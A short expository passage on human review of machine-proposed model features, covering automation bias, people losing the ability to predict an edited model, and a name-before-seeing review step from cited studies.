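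A common compromise is to have a program list features and a person approve them. This saves time, but the person can no longer add what the list leaves out. If the program proposes only objects, for example, someone approving concepts for a bone-age model won't find the blurred background on the list. The person may also defer to the program. When the co-editing program kept rejecting the age of a house as a factor, one of Chen and colleagues' participants concluded, "maybe I should just follow the AI". Another didn't insist on their own structure because they expected the program to produce a better one.

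The person loses understanding too. People who could only read a decision tree were much worse at predicting the model's answers than people who had edited one. Someone who can't predict a model is less likely to notice when a correction has gone wrong. Madsen and colleagues' first phase suggests a way to limit these losses. Before seeing the program's name for a feature, the reviewer looks at the evidence and either names the feature or calls it noise. This would be too slow for 33,000 concepts, but it is practical for the few dozen that a developer is about to delete.
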